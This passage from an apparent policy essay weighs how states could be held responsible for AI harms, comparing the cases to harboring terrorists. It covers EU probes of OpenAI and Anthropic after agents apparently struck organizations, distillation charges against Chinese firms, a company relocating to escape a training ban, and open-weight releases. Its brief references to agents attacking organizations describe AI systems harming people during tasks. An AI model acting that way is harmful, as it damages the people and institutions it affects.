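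The European Commission, the EU's executive, pursued the companies rather than the American government. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU, and that formal investigations could open in December or January. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. But the act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers what happened.

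Europe can take this route because both companies do business there, whereas al-Qaeda had no European business to penalize. An accuser that can penalize the company directly has little need to coerce the host state, and the penalty falls on the company that made the mistake. A small country lacks this option if the company could easily give up its market.

### The distillation charge

The American complaint about distillation resembles an accusation of harboring more closely, because it names both the companies and a government that allegedly knew. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models through millions of requests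 since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used networks of intermediaries to get around American restrictions, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

In 2002, the White House's word "knowingly" required a harborer to be aware of what it was harboring. CyberScoop reports that the agencies see distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, which would go beyond toleration. But the sentence it quotes from them describes the companies' strategy, not the government's. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called an earlier version of the charge "pure slander." Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the evidence behind "likely."

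The comparison to harboring is weakest on the gravity of the harm. The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique, and they describe a breach of the American companies' terms of use. The main damage is to those companies' profits and their lead over China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House official's more serious concern that distillation can strip out a model's safeguards. A copied model without safeguards could endanger people in many countries, but the danger would come from releasing the model, regardless of how the company had trained it.

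The US response was correspondingly mild. TechRadar reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. As with Pakistan, the United States wanted other things from the country it was accusing. President Trump was about to visit Beijing, where Axios expected him to seek economic concessions.

### A company that moves to escape a ban

Suppose the United States and China have banned training above a certain scale. An American company moves its engineers and 20,000 chips to a country of two million people, which offers cheap power and promises not to regulate the company for ten years. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that a company can generally get around a local ban by moving. Washington and Beijing send the country's government test results suggesting that the next model would be dangerous, and ask it to stop the training. The government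 refuses because the company provides a fifth of its tax revenue.

This is the closest of the four cases to Afghanistan under the Taliban. The host knows about the danger, could cut off the electricity in an afternoon and has refused to. Its accusers have already given up at home what they want the host to give up. They could probably coerce the host, because the company brings in money but has no popular following or armed fighters, and the host could not withstand pressure from both powers.

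The host still has two good replies. If it never signed the ban, it has not broken any rule it agreed to. It can also say that the large states grew rich and powerful from AI before they closed it to everyone else. The accusers could answer the fairness complaint by replacing the host's lost tax revenue and sharing the benefits of existing models. They would also have many options to try before using force, because the company needs replacement chips, foreign customers, and engineers who may want to go home.

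Scher and colleagues made the threat of force explicit in their draft agreement partly because clear incentives work better, including on governments that wrongly think a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. A warning is most useful before the company arrives, when the host has less to lose by turning it away. States that issue the warning should demand that the host shut down the training and put the chips under supervision, rather than just expel the company, because expulsion might only move the danger, as it did when Sudan expelled bin Laden.

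### A model that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model, and its developer cannot see what they do with it or stop them. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a powerful model's weights, and a gang in a third country uses the model to shut down hospitals in Europe. China could not recall the weights, so European pressure would punish China without ending the danger. Only the government of the country where the gang operates could still act.

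The Chinese government would be accountable for letting the company publish. Webster told Hendrix that Xi's speech in July seemed to favor releasing models openly, but that Chinese policy also calls for "secure and controllable" technology. He was not confident that the open releases would continue indefinitely. China would be doing more than tolerating the releases if it promoted open models after tests had shown that one of them was dangerous.

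But open models also help the people who might complain about them. When Hugging Face was investigating the July attack by American models, its staff reportedly found that the safeguards on paid American models hindered their work. They turned to Chinese open models, which helped them respond. Nguyen thinks criminals will gain more than defenders, at least at first, because criminals need to find only one weakness among everything defenders have to protect.

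Other states could therefore reasonably ask the host to have powerful future models tested before publication and to hold back any that fail. Denmark's phrase "all reasonable measures" might already cover this. The host could comply without closing the company, and other governments could check whether the test results were published before the weights.
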